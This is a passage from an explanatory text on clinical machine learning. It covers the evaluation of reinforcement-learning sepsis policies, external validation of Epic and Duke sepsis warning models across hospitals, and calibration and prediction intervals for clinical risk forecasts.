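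Searching for the best action can favour one that did well by chance in a few patients. If only three patients in a given state got a high dose of vasopressor and no fluid, and all three survived, that choice appears to have a 100% survival rate. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, reduce this risk by ruling out actions that clinicians rarely took in similar patients. This keeps the policy closer to the data but limits how much it can differ from current practice.

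The learned policy also depends on the choice of reward. Survival is a clear measure but is known only at the end of the stay, so it gives little information about any single dose. Blood pressure gives quicker feedback, but a policy can raise it without helping the patient. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) attributes the difficulty of judging treatments, both during learning and afterwards, to a poor understanding of sepsis.

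### Why a policy's value is hard to estimate

Researchers usually cannot try a new treatment policy on patients, so they use old records to estimate how well it would have worked. A common method gives more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the policy would have. If the policy would choose a dose 90% of the time and doctors chose it 30% of the time, receiving that dose triples a patient's weight. The estimated survival rate is the weighted average of survival over all patients.

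As with the weights for confounding, a few patients can dominate. The effective sample size measures this:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights.

If one patient in a study has a weight of 100 and the other 999 have weights of 0.1, the effective sample size is about four, meaning the study provides only about as much information as four equally weighted patients would.

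Sun and Tang used 18,377 intensive care stays of patients with sepsis to train and test policies, setting aside 15% (about 2,760 stays) for the final test. Survival was 94.1% under the clinicians' own decisions. These results are for their more stable type of policy, trained and tested with the same window length.

| Window | Estimated survival | 95% interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
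| 1 hour | 95.8% | 93.5–97.9% | 48 |
| 2 hours | 95.2% | 92.6–97.1% | 81 |
| 4 hours | 94.9% | 92.5–96.7% | 162 |
| 8 hours | 94.1% | 92.0–95.7% | 306 |

The paper favours windows of one or two hours, but every interval in the table includes the clinicians' 94.1%. Shorter windows mean more decisions per patient and so more extreme weights, which means the highest estimate is also based on the least information. One of the less stable policies had an estimated survival of 96.9% with an effective sample size of about two. A researcher who picks the policy with the best estimate is likely to pick an unstable one. Sun and Tang set a minimum effective sample size to prevent this, but acknowledge that they chose it by hand.

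Another method, fitted Q-evaluation, trains a second model to predict the total reward a policy would earn. It avoids extreme weights, but it learns from the same records and can repeat their errors. An abstract in AMIA's *Code Red on the Range* (2026), a conference session on sepsis, describes a policy that lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, although rising lactate is a sign of worsening shock. According to the abstract, standard measures such as fitted Q-evaluation cannot detect this kind of fault.

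### The dispute over time windows

Grouping records into time windows can also change the apparent order of events. Suppose a patient's glucose is 14 mmol/L at 09:00, a nurse raises the insulin dose at 09:14, and glucose falls to 8 mmol/L by 11:30. A researcher using four-hour windows has to decide which glucose measurements to pair with the insulin change.

Pairing the insulin dose with the average glucose from 08:00 to 12:00 leaks future information, because that average includes readings taken after the insulin began to work. The model is then given a glucose level that the nurse could not have known. This leakage comes from the effect of the treatment, unlike leakage in sepsis labels, which comes from clinicians' suspicion. Frost, Vaidya and Harris report in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) that Tang, Yao and colleagues showed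 the risk for sepsis policies in *Off by a beat* (2026). The recommended remedy is to shift the measurements so that each treatment is paired with those from the previous window. Sun and Tang also use a shifted arrangement.

Frost and colleagues accept that the shift prevents this leak, but found that it creates another error. In the example, the shift pairs the insulin change with glucose from 04:00 to 08:00, which might have been a normal 8. The reading of 14 that prompted the change falls in the next window, so it looks like a result of the insulin. A model could learn from such records that extra insulin raises glucose.

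To see how often this happens, Frost and colleagues studied 12,238 intensive care patients on continuous insulin. They found 39,342 cases in which staff raised the insulin after a high reading and 2,049 in which they lowered or stopped it after a low one. The median delay was 14 minutes after high readings and 8 minutes after low ones. With one-hour windows, the reading and the response fell in the same window in more than 70% of these pairs, so the shift reversed their order. The share grew with longer windows.

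Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. Two events 14 minutes apart have about a 77% chance of falling in the same one-hour window and a 94% chance of falling in the same four-hour window. If doctors adjust a drug two hours after the reading that prompted the change, the chance that both fall in the same four-hour window is only 50%. The figure for insulin therefore may not apply to fluids and vasopressors in sepsis.

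Averaging also hides dangerous values. A patient with glucose readings of 3 and 11 mmol/L, one low and one high, has a normal average of 7.

Frost and colleagues then tested the consequences in a simulator with 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. A trained policy stood in for a competent clinician and changed the insulin at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. The researchers trained three algorithms on the resulting records, either with the original timing or after regrouping, and tested how each one treated virtual patients who were not in the training data.

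Models trained on records grouped into four-hour windows scored up to 60% lower than models trained on the original timing, and all of them did worse than the simulated clinician. Fitted Q-evaluation was fairly accurate on the original records, but on the grouped records it predicted rewards 1.5 to 3 times as high as the models achieved. A team that relied on the grouped records could therefore take a harmful policy into a trial.

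The simulation may exaggerate the harm for sepsis. Its virtual clinician made a decision about once an hour on average, so a four-hour window merged three or four decisions. The intervals were also random, whereas real staff act sooner when a patient is getting worse. But no comparable test shows that sepsis policies avoid the problem. Shorter windows merge fewer decisions, but they are only a partial solution. Most insulin pairs were reversed even with one-hour windows, and Sun and Tang show that the effective sample size shrinks quickly as windows get shorter.

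Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original times and giving the algorithm the duration of each decision. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* described a way to do this in 2022, but few researchers have adopted it. Of the 50 studies Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 regrouped their data and only one explicitly modelled irregular decision times.

### The vasopressin study

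The strongest recent case for a learned policy concerns vasopressin, a second drug for patients whose blood pressure stays low on norepinephrine. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for deciding each hour whether to start vasopressin, a narrower task than the AI Clinician's. They used data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals for training and tested the policy on the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other American hospitals.

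Under the policy, 87% of these patients would have started vasopressin, compared with 31% under their doctors' care. They would also have started it earlier, at a median of four hours after the onset of shock instead of five, and while receiving a lower dose of norepinephrine. After adjustment for recorded confounders, the odds of death in hospital were lower when treatment matched the policy (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

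Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that an unmeasured confounder could explain the link between matching the policy and death if it were associated with each by a risk ratio of about 1.46. A confounder that strong is plausible in septic shock. For example, how quickly surgeons drain an infected abscess could affect both, and the study had no data on it.

They also tested whether matching the policy was linked to dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered time block. There should be no such link, and they found no clear one. But how ill a patient is should not affect that outcome either, so the test could hardly have detected confounding by severity.

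The link with mortality was no longer statistically significant when the analysis used two-hour windows, equal weights for the parts of the reward, or a discount of 0.95 instead of 0.99. The policy was also linked to less than half the odds of needing a kidney machine (odds ratio 0.47). That is a surprisingly large effect for starting a drug somewhat earlier and may be a sign of confounding.

In the study, patients treated in line with the policy died less often across several sets of hospitals, after adjustment for what the records contained. This does not show that following the policy would save lives, and Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before doctors use it at the bedside.

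Few learned policies have been tested in prospective human trials. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, three had run such a trial, two used a simulator, and 45 relied on old records alone. The human trials covered type 2 diabetes, brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and incontinence after prostate surgery, but not sepsis.

### Automated insulin delivery

In automated insulin delivery, a glucose forecast sets the dose directly. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and a controller uses the readings to adjust an insulin pump. Tandem's Control-IQ controller forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead. It reduces the background insulin if the forecast is below 6.25 mmol/L, stops it below 3.9 and increases it above 8.9. Other controllers make counterfactual forecasts of glucose under several possible doses and choose the dose that brings it closest to the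 target.

Predicting how insulin will affect a patient's glucose is much easier than predicting how sepsis will respond to treatment. Decades of experiments have measured how insulin lowers glucose, so developers do not have to estimate the effect from confounded records. The next glucose reading arrives within minutes and shows whether the forecast was wrong. Developers can also test a controller in the simulator that Frost and colleagues used, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts in place of animal studies before human trials.

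Users of most automated insulin pumps still have to enter their meals, because insulin under the skin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect, while a sugary drink raises glucose within minutes. The pump also cannot remove insulin it has already given, so if someone goes for a run soon after a large dose, their glucose may fall too low even after the pump stops. Controllers therefore cap their doses and sound an alarm when glucose is low. If Control-IQ gets no sensor readings for about 20 minutes, the pump returns to a preset background rate.

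Some documented failures came from the equipment used with the forecast. In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of its phone app that could drain the pump's battery until it stopped delivering insulin, and the FDA listed 224 reported injuries. In November 2025 the sensor maker Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors could give falsely low readings. It had reports of more than 700 serious injuries and seven deaths possibly linked to the fault, not only among people with automated pumps. A controller that receives falsely low readings withholds insulin the person needs, and the next reading does not correct the mistake because it comes from the same faulty sensor.

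## Validating a warning model in a new hospital

A hospital gets slower feedback on a sepsis model than on an insulin controller, so its staff could follow poor alerts for years unless somebody checks them. The hospital cannot safely rely on the developer's own figures, as experience with the first Epic model at Michigan showed. External validation means testing a finished model on patients from a place or period that its developers did not use. A hospital can do most of this before any clinician sees a score.

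### Writing the protocol first

The team should write its protocol before it sees any results, because otherwise it may start to favour choices that make the model look better than it is. The protocol should specify the label, horizon, exclusions and model version, the existing tools to compare the model with, the subgroups to examine, and the results that would lead the hospital to reject the model.

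It should also state how many patients the test needs. The 95% margin of error for a sensitivity is roughly

1.96 × √(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / number of cases).

In the hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 20 had sepsis and the model flagged 12 of them, a sensitivity of 60%. The margin of error is 21 percentage points, so the true sensitivity could be from about 39% to 81%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would require about 370 sepsis cases, or about 18,500 patients at 2% prevalence.

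For writing up such a test, most journals now use the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a checklist of 27 items for studies that build or test prediction models. Researchers following it should define the outcome and its horizon, justify the sample size, explain how they handled missing data and describe how their patients differ from those used to build the model. They should also report accuracy with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and any differences between hospitals that they examined.

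The checklist covers only reporting. Researchers who follow it either say where readers can find the protocol or state that they did not prepare one, so a study without a protocol can still comply. Collins and colleagues point readers to a separate tool, PROBAST, for judging a study's quality. Studies that follow the checklist can also contain errors. Wong and colleagues used it for their test of the second Epic model, but their text gives 221,695 stays without sepsis, while the figures for their four sites add up to 219,690. The choice between counting stays and counting predictions can change an AUROC from excellent to poor, but no item specifically covers it.

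### One patient's day, counted two ways

In this example with invented scores, a model with an alert threshold of 25 scores the woman on the surgical ward every three hours. She meets the sepsis criteria at 18:00, and the team has chosen an eight-hour horizon.

| Time | Score | Alert | Sepsis within 8 hours | Result |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | 8 | No | No | Correct |
| 03:00 | 31 | Yes | No | False alert |
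| 06:00 | 12 | No | No | Correct |
| 09:00 | 14 | No | No | Correct |
| 12:00 | 22 | No | Yes | Missed |
| 15:00 | 34 | Yes | Yes | True alert |

Prediction-level evaluation uses all six rows. One of the two alerts was correct, so the PPV is 50%. The model flagged one of the two scores that came within eight hours of sepsis, so the sensitivity is also 50%.

Encounter-level evaluation counts the patient's whole stay as one success because her highest score before sepsis, 34, was above the threshold. It does not count the false alert at 03:00 as an error. Wong and colleagues measured lead time from the first score above the threshold, so their method would count the 03:00 alert as a success with a lead time of 15 hours. A nurse who examined her at 03:00 and found nothing wrong would probably not call that alert a success.

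*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint from Tufts Medical Center, evaluated the second Epic model both by hospital stay and by individual prediction. It used the same 31,951 hospitalisations for both, and sepsis occurred in 1,049 of them. By stay, the AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%. To evaluate individual predictions, the researchers took each patient's highest score from the past two hours, repeated this every hour, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

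The preprint argues that the per-stay result is biased, not just an answer to a different question. For patients with sepsis, the researchers used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, a window they could identify only because they knew when sepsis began. For everyone else, they used the highest score of the whole stay. Sensitivity and specificity therefore cover different periods, and an AUROC that combines them does not match any decision a clinician makes. False alerts that septic patients had before the window were not counted. Patients without sepsis also stayed for a median of only 4.7 hours, so most had little time to set off a false alert.

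That last bias depends on which patients are included. The Tufts data included emergency visits that ended within hours. In the Michigan study by Kamran and colleagues, patients without sepsis stayed much longer, which probably had the opposite effect. Per-stay results are therefore hard to compare between hospitals with very different lengths of stay.

The drop at Tufts is also unusually large. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that the same Epic model, also with an eight-hour horizon, had an AUROC of 0.89 per stay and 0.84 per prediction at the Mass General Brigham health system. At the four sites Wong and colleagues studied, the AUROC fell by 0.03 to 0.07 with a four-hour horizon.

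The averaging method may explain part of this. The Tufts researchers calculated a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay and then averaged them, whereas the other two studies appear to have ranked all predictions together. Ranking them together raises the AUROC of a model that gives high scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis begins. Averaging by hour removes that advantage and gives weight to later hours, when very few patients develop sepsis. Tufts also used Epic's general version of the model, while the other hospitals had trained or tuned theirs on their own patients. The AUROC of 0.62 may therefore underestimate how well a tuned model performs. But false alerts were common in all the studies, with a PPV at the four sites of only 2% to 4% over four hours.

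The count a hospital needs depends on how staff respond to an alert. If the first alert puts a patient on a watchlist that a sepsis nurse reviews, and later alerts change nothing, the hospital needs to know how many listed patients develop sepsis at any point in their stay. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to evaluate 4 to 8 alerts per case of sepsis on that basis, compared with 21 to 35 if sepsis had to begin within 12 hours. The higher figures apply if every alert sends a doctor to the bedside. A watchlist team can also avoid much of the bias by applying one rule to all patients, such as counting the first alert after arrival whether or not sepsis follows.

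### Running the model in silent mode

In silent mode, the model scores live patients but clinicians cannot see the output. This exposes problems that a test on old records can hide, such as results that reach the model late or inputs that do not match the hospital's own records. Mass General Brigham had to map each of the model's inputs to its local equivalent, and treated a missing oxygen entry as meaning that the patient was breathing ordinary air. That is usually right, but if one ward recorded oxygen in a field that the model did not read, the model would score that ward's sickest patients as if they were breathing ordinary air.

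The health system trained the second Epic model on about 250,000 of its own encounters from early 2023. It then ran the model silently at nine hospitals from March to August 2024, covering 198,494 encounters. The software stored a new score for each patient every 15 minutes, and nobody changed the model during the test. The researchers read 35 patient records to check that their software applied the sepsis definitions correctly.

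Because no clinician saw a score, the alerts could not affect the labels. But the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study already relied on alerts from the first Epic model, so they switched to the second and collected data after it went live. The alerts may therefore have helped to produce some of the positive labels that made them count as correct, as in the Houston study of the first model. An alert can also lead to early treatment that prevents organ failure, in which case a useful warning counts as false. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (2020) describes a related problem with Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University. The model could prompt treatment for patients who never developed sepsis, and anyone retraining it on later records would have to allow for that.

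Wong and colleagues give two reasons to think that alerts did little to raise the number of recorded sepsis cases in their study. Sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched models, and staff had already been receiving alerts through the same workflow. These are reasonable arguments against a sudden increase, but the first model's alerts may already have been raising the number of recorded cases before the switch. The researchers would have preferred to test both models without showing staff the alerts, but the hospitals needed a working alert.

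### Four health systems, one model

Wong and colleagues ran the largest test of the second Epic model so far, covering 227,091 encounters between August 2023 and March 2025, of which 7,401 involved sepsis. Each site had tuned the model on its own past patients. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score cutoff at each one that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

| Per-stay results | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
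|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Cases beginning in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score giving 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead time, hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
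| Sepsis cases without a usable score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The AUROCs are about as good as Epic's own, 0.83 to 0.86. But a threshold that works at one hospital can fail at another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. If Emory had used Michigan's threshold of 14, it would have caught more than 60% but had more false alerts.

Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections patients arrive with than those that begin in hospital. The two sites with the lower AUROCs, Michigan and Oregon, are also specialist centres with more complicated patients. The Mass General Brigham results support this explanation because they come from one trained model in one health system. That model's AUROC with an eight-hour horizon was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly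 everyone has abnormal readings.

The number of short visits probably affects the AUROC too. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis. These patients are easy to rank below someone with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among the 43,247 patients admitted through the emergency department. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the median encounter lasted about five hours or less at Emory and MetroHealth, compared with roughly a day at Michigan and Oregon. Some of Emory and MetroHealth's advantage may therefore come from large numbers of people with minor problems, and the model may work no better for their inpatients than for Michigan's.

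Their warnings also gave less notice, since sepsis that begins in the emergency department leaves little time to warn. Oregon's median lead time of 10.3 hours is hard to reconcile with a median of 7.2 hours from arrival to sepsis, unless the model caught mainly the later cases. The paper's discussion also gives a different range of lead times, 1.5 to 9.1 hours, so these figures call for some caution.

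The last row of the table covers the early cases that the study excluded because they had no blood count. Epic considers first-hour scores too variable to use without one. If these cases count as missed, sensitivity drops from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Emergency department staff were already assessing most of these patients, so an alert might have added little.

### A model that travelled well

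Duke trained Sepsis Watch, a recurrent network, on records from 2014 and 2015 and has used it since 2018. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio and found an AUROC between 0.906 and 0.960. The study's preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, reports a PPV of 16% to 24% at 60% sensitivity, similar to the second Epic model's, and average lead times of about three and a half to five hours.

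So a model can work in another state, and on records five years newer, without local training. However, the test was easier than the one Epic's model faced. All four departments belong to one health system. The researchers used only the first 36 hours of each visit, which leaves out most sepsis that begins during a long stay, and they excluded patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival. They defined sepsis by a blood culture, abnormal vital signs or white cell counts, and signs of organ damage, rather than by Sepsis-3. They also used past records, so they did not test whether live data would reach the model correctly.

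The preprint is less reliable on workload. One part reports an average of 7 alerts a day for the largest department and another reports 29, both at a PPV of 20% and with fairly similar sensitivity. A department deciding how many nurses it needs to answer alerts would have to count the alerts itself.

### Comparing it with the existing score

A new model has to beat whatever the hospital already uses. Hospitals with the first Epic model have a strong case for switching to the second, which did better at every threshold at all four sites. The first model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across those sites, and its PPV ranged from 7% to 14% at the same sensitivity.

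Replacing a points score with a complex model is harder to justify. *Complex models, marginal benefits* compared several ways of predicting death within 24 hours, using records from 15 Danish hospitals between 2018 and 2023. NEWS had an AUROC of 0.902. Boosted trees that also used laboratory results, age, sex and medical history reached 0.932. NEWS without blood pressure or temperature reached 0.879, and adding age and sex raised this to 0.908, slightly above the full version of NEWS. The researchers weighted patients to account for treatment, because otherwise a correct warning looks like a false alarm when doctors save the patient.

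They also measured net benefit, which counts correct warnings and subtracts a penalty for false ones:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t).

Net benefit is the number of correct warnings minus the number of false alerts multiplied by t / (1 − t), where t is the risk at which a doctor would act. If t is 5%, t / (1 − t) is 1/19, so 19 false alerts cancel out one correct warning. Suppose NEWS correctly flags 40 patients who die among 10,000 patients, with 380 false alerts. Its net benefit is 40 − 380/19, or 20 per 10,000 patients. A model that flags 42 of the patients who die, with the same number of false alerts, has a net benefit of 22 per 10,000, which is 2 more than NEWS.

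The final version of the Danish study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, covered 2,080,765 encounters. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the boosted trees correctly identified at most 1.9 more deaths per 10,000 patients than NEWS, or one more for about every 5,300 patients. The gain was 0.9 per 10,000 among patients with a NEWS total of 0 to 4, and 78.1 per 10,000, or one in 128, among those with a total of 7 or more.

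Part of that contrast arises because net benefit can never exceed the share of patients who die, and patients with high scores die far more often. Even so, a hospital could reasonably run a complex model only for its sickest patients. However, a NEWS of 7 already calls for continuous monitoring, so an additional warning may change their care less than one would expect from the numbers. The shorter version of NEWS showed the same pattern, losing 0.1 correct identifications per 10,000 in the low-risk group and 60.2 in the high-risk group. Nurses might save time by skipping blood pressure and temperature for stable patients, but hospitals would need a trial to learn how safe that is for patients who then get worse.

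The Danish result may not hold for every model or outcome. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores for clinical deterioration in 362,926 patient encounters in the United States. A machine learning model called eCART had an AUROC of 0.895, against 0.831 for NEWS. This gap was about twice as large as the one in Denmark.

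### Comparing it with clinicians

The model can also be compared with the staff's own judgement. Wong and colleagues moved the time of each sepsis case back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, if that order came before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria, and ignored later predictions. The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Correct alerts came a median of 1.4 hours before the first such order at Emory and 7.1 hours before it at Michigan.

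This is much better than the first model's 0.47 in the study by Kamran and colleagues. But staff could see the alerts. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture, the model appears to have been ahead of the doctor, who might have ordered the culture half an hour later anyway.

The silent test at Mass General Brigham avoids that problem. For Sepsis-3 cases, restricting the test to predictions made before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not lower the AUROC, but restricting it to predictions made before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. That drop is difficult to reconcile with the statement in the paper's discussion that accuracy did not fall significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. PPV across thresholds improved in the lactate analysis, so the restriction may have changed which patients were compared as well as the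 information available to the model.

An AUROC also doesn't show how many septic patients the model flagged before clinicians had ordered any tests or treatment, which is the number a hospital most needs. The 2021 Michigan study of the first Epic model came close by counting the 183 flagged patients who had not received timely antibiotics. A team running a silent test can produce the same count from its own records and read some of the charts to see whether an alert would have changed the patient's care.

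### Checking subgroups

A subgroup audit repeats the evaluation for separate groups of patients, usually defined by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Wong and colleagues compared sepsis rates, typical scores and AUROC between such groups. Accuracy mostly varied with a group's sepsis rate, and they found no group for which the model did much better or worse than that rate would predict. Valan and colleagues found similar accuracy for Black and White patients. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for White patients, who had more sepsis.

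AUROC can mask differences that appear once a hospital sets a threshold, as in the Tufts results by age, which all use a threshold of 25.

| Age | Stays | Sepsis cases | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 34 | 7,647 | 54 | 0.87 | 35% | 99% |
| 34 to 69 | 16,485 | 445 | 0.86 | 59% | 91% |
| Over 69 | 7,808 | 550 | 0.75 | 67% | 68% |

The model had its highest AUROC in the youngest group, yet it missed 35 of the 54 patients with sepsis in that group. Young patients with sepsis scored higher than other young patients, but most scored below the alert threshold of 25. Patients over 69 accounted for a quarter of stays and about 61% of the false alerts. An audit should therefore report sensitivity and false alerts at the threshold the hospital plans to use.

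An audit can miss real differences between patient groups when a group is small. MetroHealth had 30 Asian patients with sepsis. A sensitivity of 60% in 30 patients has a margin of error of about 18 points, so a real difference of 10 points would probably go unnoticed. Hospitals can combine several years of data or pool results with other hospitals, as Wong and colleagues did without sharing patient records.

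The label can hide unfairness. At MetroHealth, Black patients made up 43% of encounters but 30% of sepsis cases. Differences in age or reason for visit could explain this gap. But the label leaves out untreated cases, so if doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, the model could miss all of those overlooked patients and the audit results would look no worse. Reading the charts of patients in each group who died without a sepsis label is slow but would reveal some of those cases.

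### Making the decision

The hospital has options between switching the model on everywhere and rejecting it. If its results resemble those at Mass General Brigham, it could show alerts in the emergency department and keep the model silent in intensive care. If they resemble those at Tufts, it could train the model on its own patients and repeat the silent test. A high AUROC is not a good reason to use a model that flags very few patients before their doctors have acted.

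Valan and colleagues recommend setting the threshold only after a silent trial in which frontline clinicians check whether the flagged patients were worth reviewing. Those clinicians can also spot faults that don't show up in the statistics, such as repeated alerts for patients already on antibiotics.

Collins and colleagues avoid the word "validated" because they think no model can ever be called that. A test applies only to one version of a model, in one place and period. The approval should therefore name the version, the wards and the threshold, so that a change to any of them prompts a new test.

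## Calibration, uncertainty and unusual inputs

A hospital can validate a model's alerts without checking whether the percentages it shows doctors are accurate. But a doctor may start antibiotics at a 30% risk of sepsis and wait for a blood result at 12%, so wrong percentages can change treatment even if the model ranks patients well. Similarly, a blood pressure forecast with too narrow a range makes a dangerous fall look less likely than it is. Both the percentages and the ranges can be badly wrong when the inputs are unusual, such as when a patient is very sick, a result is missing or a sensor is faulty.

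### Comparing predicted risks with observed rates

The simplest check is calibration on average, which compares the average predicted risk with the share of patients who have the event. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, also describe stricter checks based on an intercept and a slope. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* gives the formula behind them:

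log-odds of the event = α + β × log-odds of the predicted risk.

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and negative below that. If the predictions are accurate, the intercept α is 0 and the slope β is 1. A negative intercept means the predicted risks are too high overall. Analysts usually hold the slope at 1 while estimating the intercept, because otherwise the two estimates affect each other.

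A calibration slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. Suppose a model predicts a 2% risk for one group of patients and a 40% risk for another, but the event occurs in 5% of the first group and 20% of the second. The predicted log-odds of the two groups differ by 3.49 but the observed log-odds by only 1.56, so the slope is about 0.45. A common cause is overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data.

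A calibration plot shows at which levels of risk a model's predictions are too high or too low. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* describes the usual method, which sorts patients by predicted risk, splits them into ten equal groups and plots each group's average prediction against its observed rate. The points should lie on the diagonal. But with 20 sepsis cases among 1,000 patients, each group has only two cases on average, so the points would be mostly noise. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without, which means about 10,000 patients at 2% prevalence. They recommend a smooth curve and warn that it can deviate from the diagonal even when the calibration intercept is near 0 and the slope is near 1.

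### Why good ranking can come with wrong risks

AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk, so two models can have nearly the same AUROC and very different calibration. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of two British heart disease scores on 2 million patients. QRISK2 had an AUROC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. The NICE version of the Framingham score overestimated risk, despite a slightly higher AUROC of 0.776. If treatment started at a predicted ten-year risk of 20%, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the Framingham score 206.

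A model often overestimates risk when it moves to a hospital where the disease is rarer, but the disease rate does not reliably predict the direction of the error. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease developed on data from 18 centres, where 31% of patients had the disease. The model overestimated risk in Innsbruck even though the disease was more common there, at 44%. Its calibration intercept was −1.04 and its slope was 0.63.

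Some scores look like percentages but are not probabilities. The Hypotension Prediction Index runs from 0 to 100, but in the Dutch comparison by Rellum and colleagues, only 31% of its immediate alerts at 85 or more were correct. Training methods can also inflate a score. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) introduced COMPOSER, a sepsis model that produces a score between 0 and 1. Half the hourly records in its training batches were septic, compared with only about 4% in its intensive care test. If the model were perfectly calibrated to its training batches, a score of 0.56, its alert threshold in intensive care, would mean a real risk of about 5%.

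### Recalibrating a model

Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 12% on a ward where 4% of patients have the event. The log-odds of 12% is −1.99 and that of 4% is −3.18, so the simplest correction lowers every patient's log-odds by about 1.19, which multiplies the odds by 0.306.

| Original prediction | After recalibration |
|---:|---:|
| 2% | 0.6% |
| 12% | 4.0% |
| 30% | 11.6% |
| 90% | 73.3% |

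The order of the patients stays the same, but any alert threshold has to change too. If the ward kept its threshold at 30%, only patients whose original prediction was above 58% would trigger an alert.

The figure of 1.19 is approximate, because shifting every patient's log-odds does not shift the log-odds of the average risk by exactly the same amount. If half the patients had a predicted risk of 4% and half 20%, the average would be 12%, and lowering every log-odds by 1.19 would reduce it to 4.2%. Fitting the intercept to the patients' data would give a shift of 1.23, which reduces the average to 4%.

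Changing the intercept cannot correct a wrong slope. In the earlier example, a shift that brought the 40% predictions down to the correct 20% would also reduce the 2% predictions to 0.8%, although 5% of those patients have the event. The team must also refit the slope. If the model overestimates risk on surgical wards and underestimates it on cancer wards, no single intercept and slope can fix both, and the team may need to refit the whole model, which takes much more data. In Innsbruck, where the researchers had 4,888 patients, refitting the model improved its calibration. A team should check any correction on later patients, because it will look good on those used to fit it.

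### Ranges around a forecast

A forecast of a measurement should come with a prediction interval, such as "a mean arterial pressure of 65 to 83 mmHg in one hour, with 80% confidence". Coverage is the share of later readings that fall inside such intervals, and here it should be about 80%. Sharpness is how narrow the intervals are. An interval of 40 to 130 mmHg would contain nearly every reading but be almost useless to a doctor.

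Errors in coverage matter most at the interval's limits. An 80% interval normally leaves a 10% chance of a reading below it and a 10% chance of one above. If the intervals actually contain only 40% of readings and the misses are evenly split, the chance that this patient's MAP will fall below the lower limit of 65 is 30% rather than 10%.

Two recent studies tested the prediction intervals of general-purpose pretrained models, which is separate from testing how accurately they forecast vital signs. One of them, *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025), compared five such models with two older methods on six datasets. At each of nine predicted levels, it compared the predicted share of readings below that level with the actual share, then averaged the gaps. The average gap was mostly around 5 percentage points or less for the pretrained models, which were better calibrated than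 the older methods on nearly every dataset. Over short horizons, the pretrained models were not consistently too confident or too cautious, but they became overconfident when they made long forecasts by feeding their own predictions back in as data.

Only two of the six datasets were about health, and together they supplied about 3% of the forecasts. One had glucose readings from 16 people over ten days, and the other had heart rates from volunteers during a meditation exercise. On the glucose data, the models were well calibrated but not sharp. For four of the five models, the intervals averaged more than 90% of the width of the ordinary spread of a person's readings. Someone deciding whether to eat before a run would learn little from intervals that wide.

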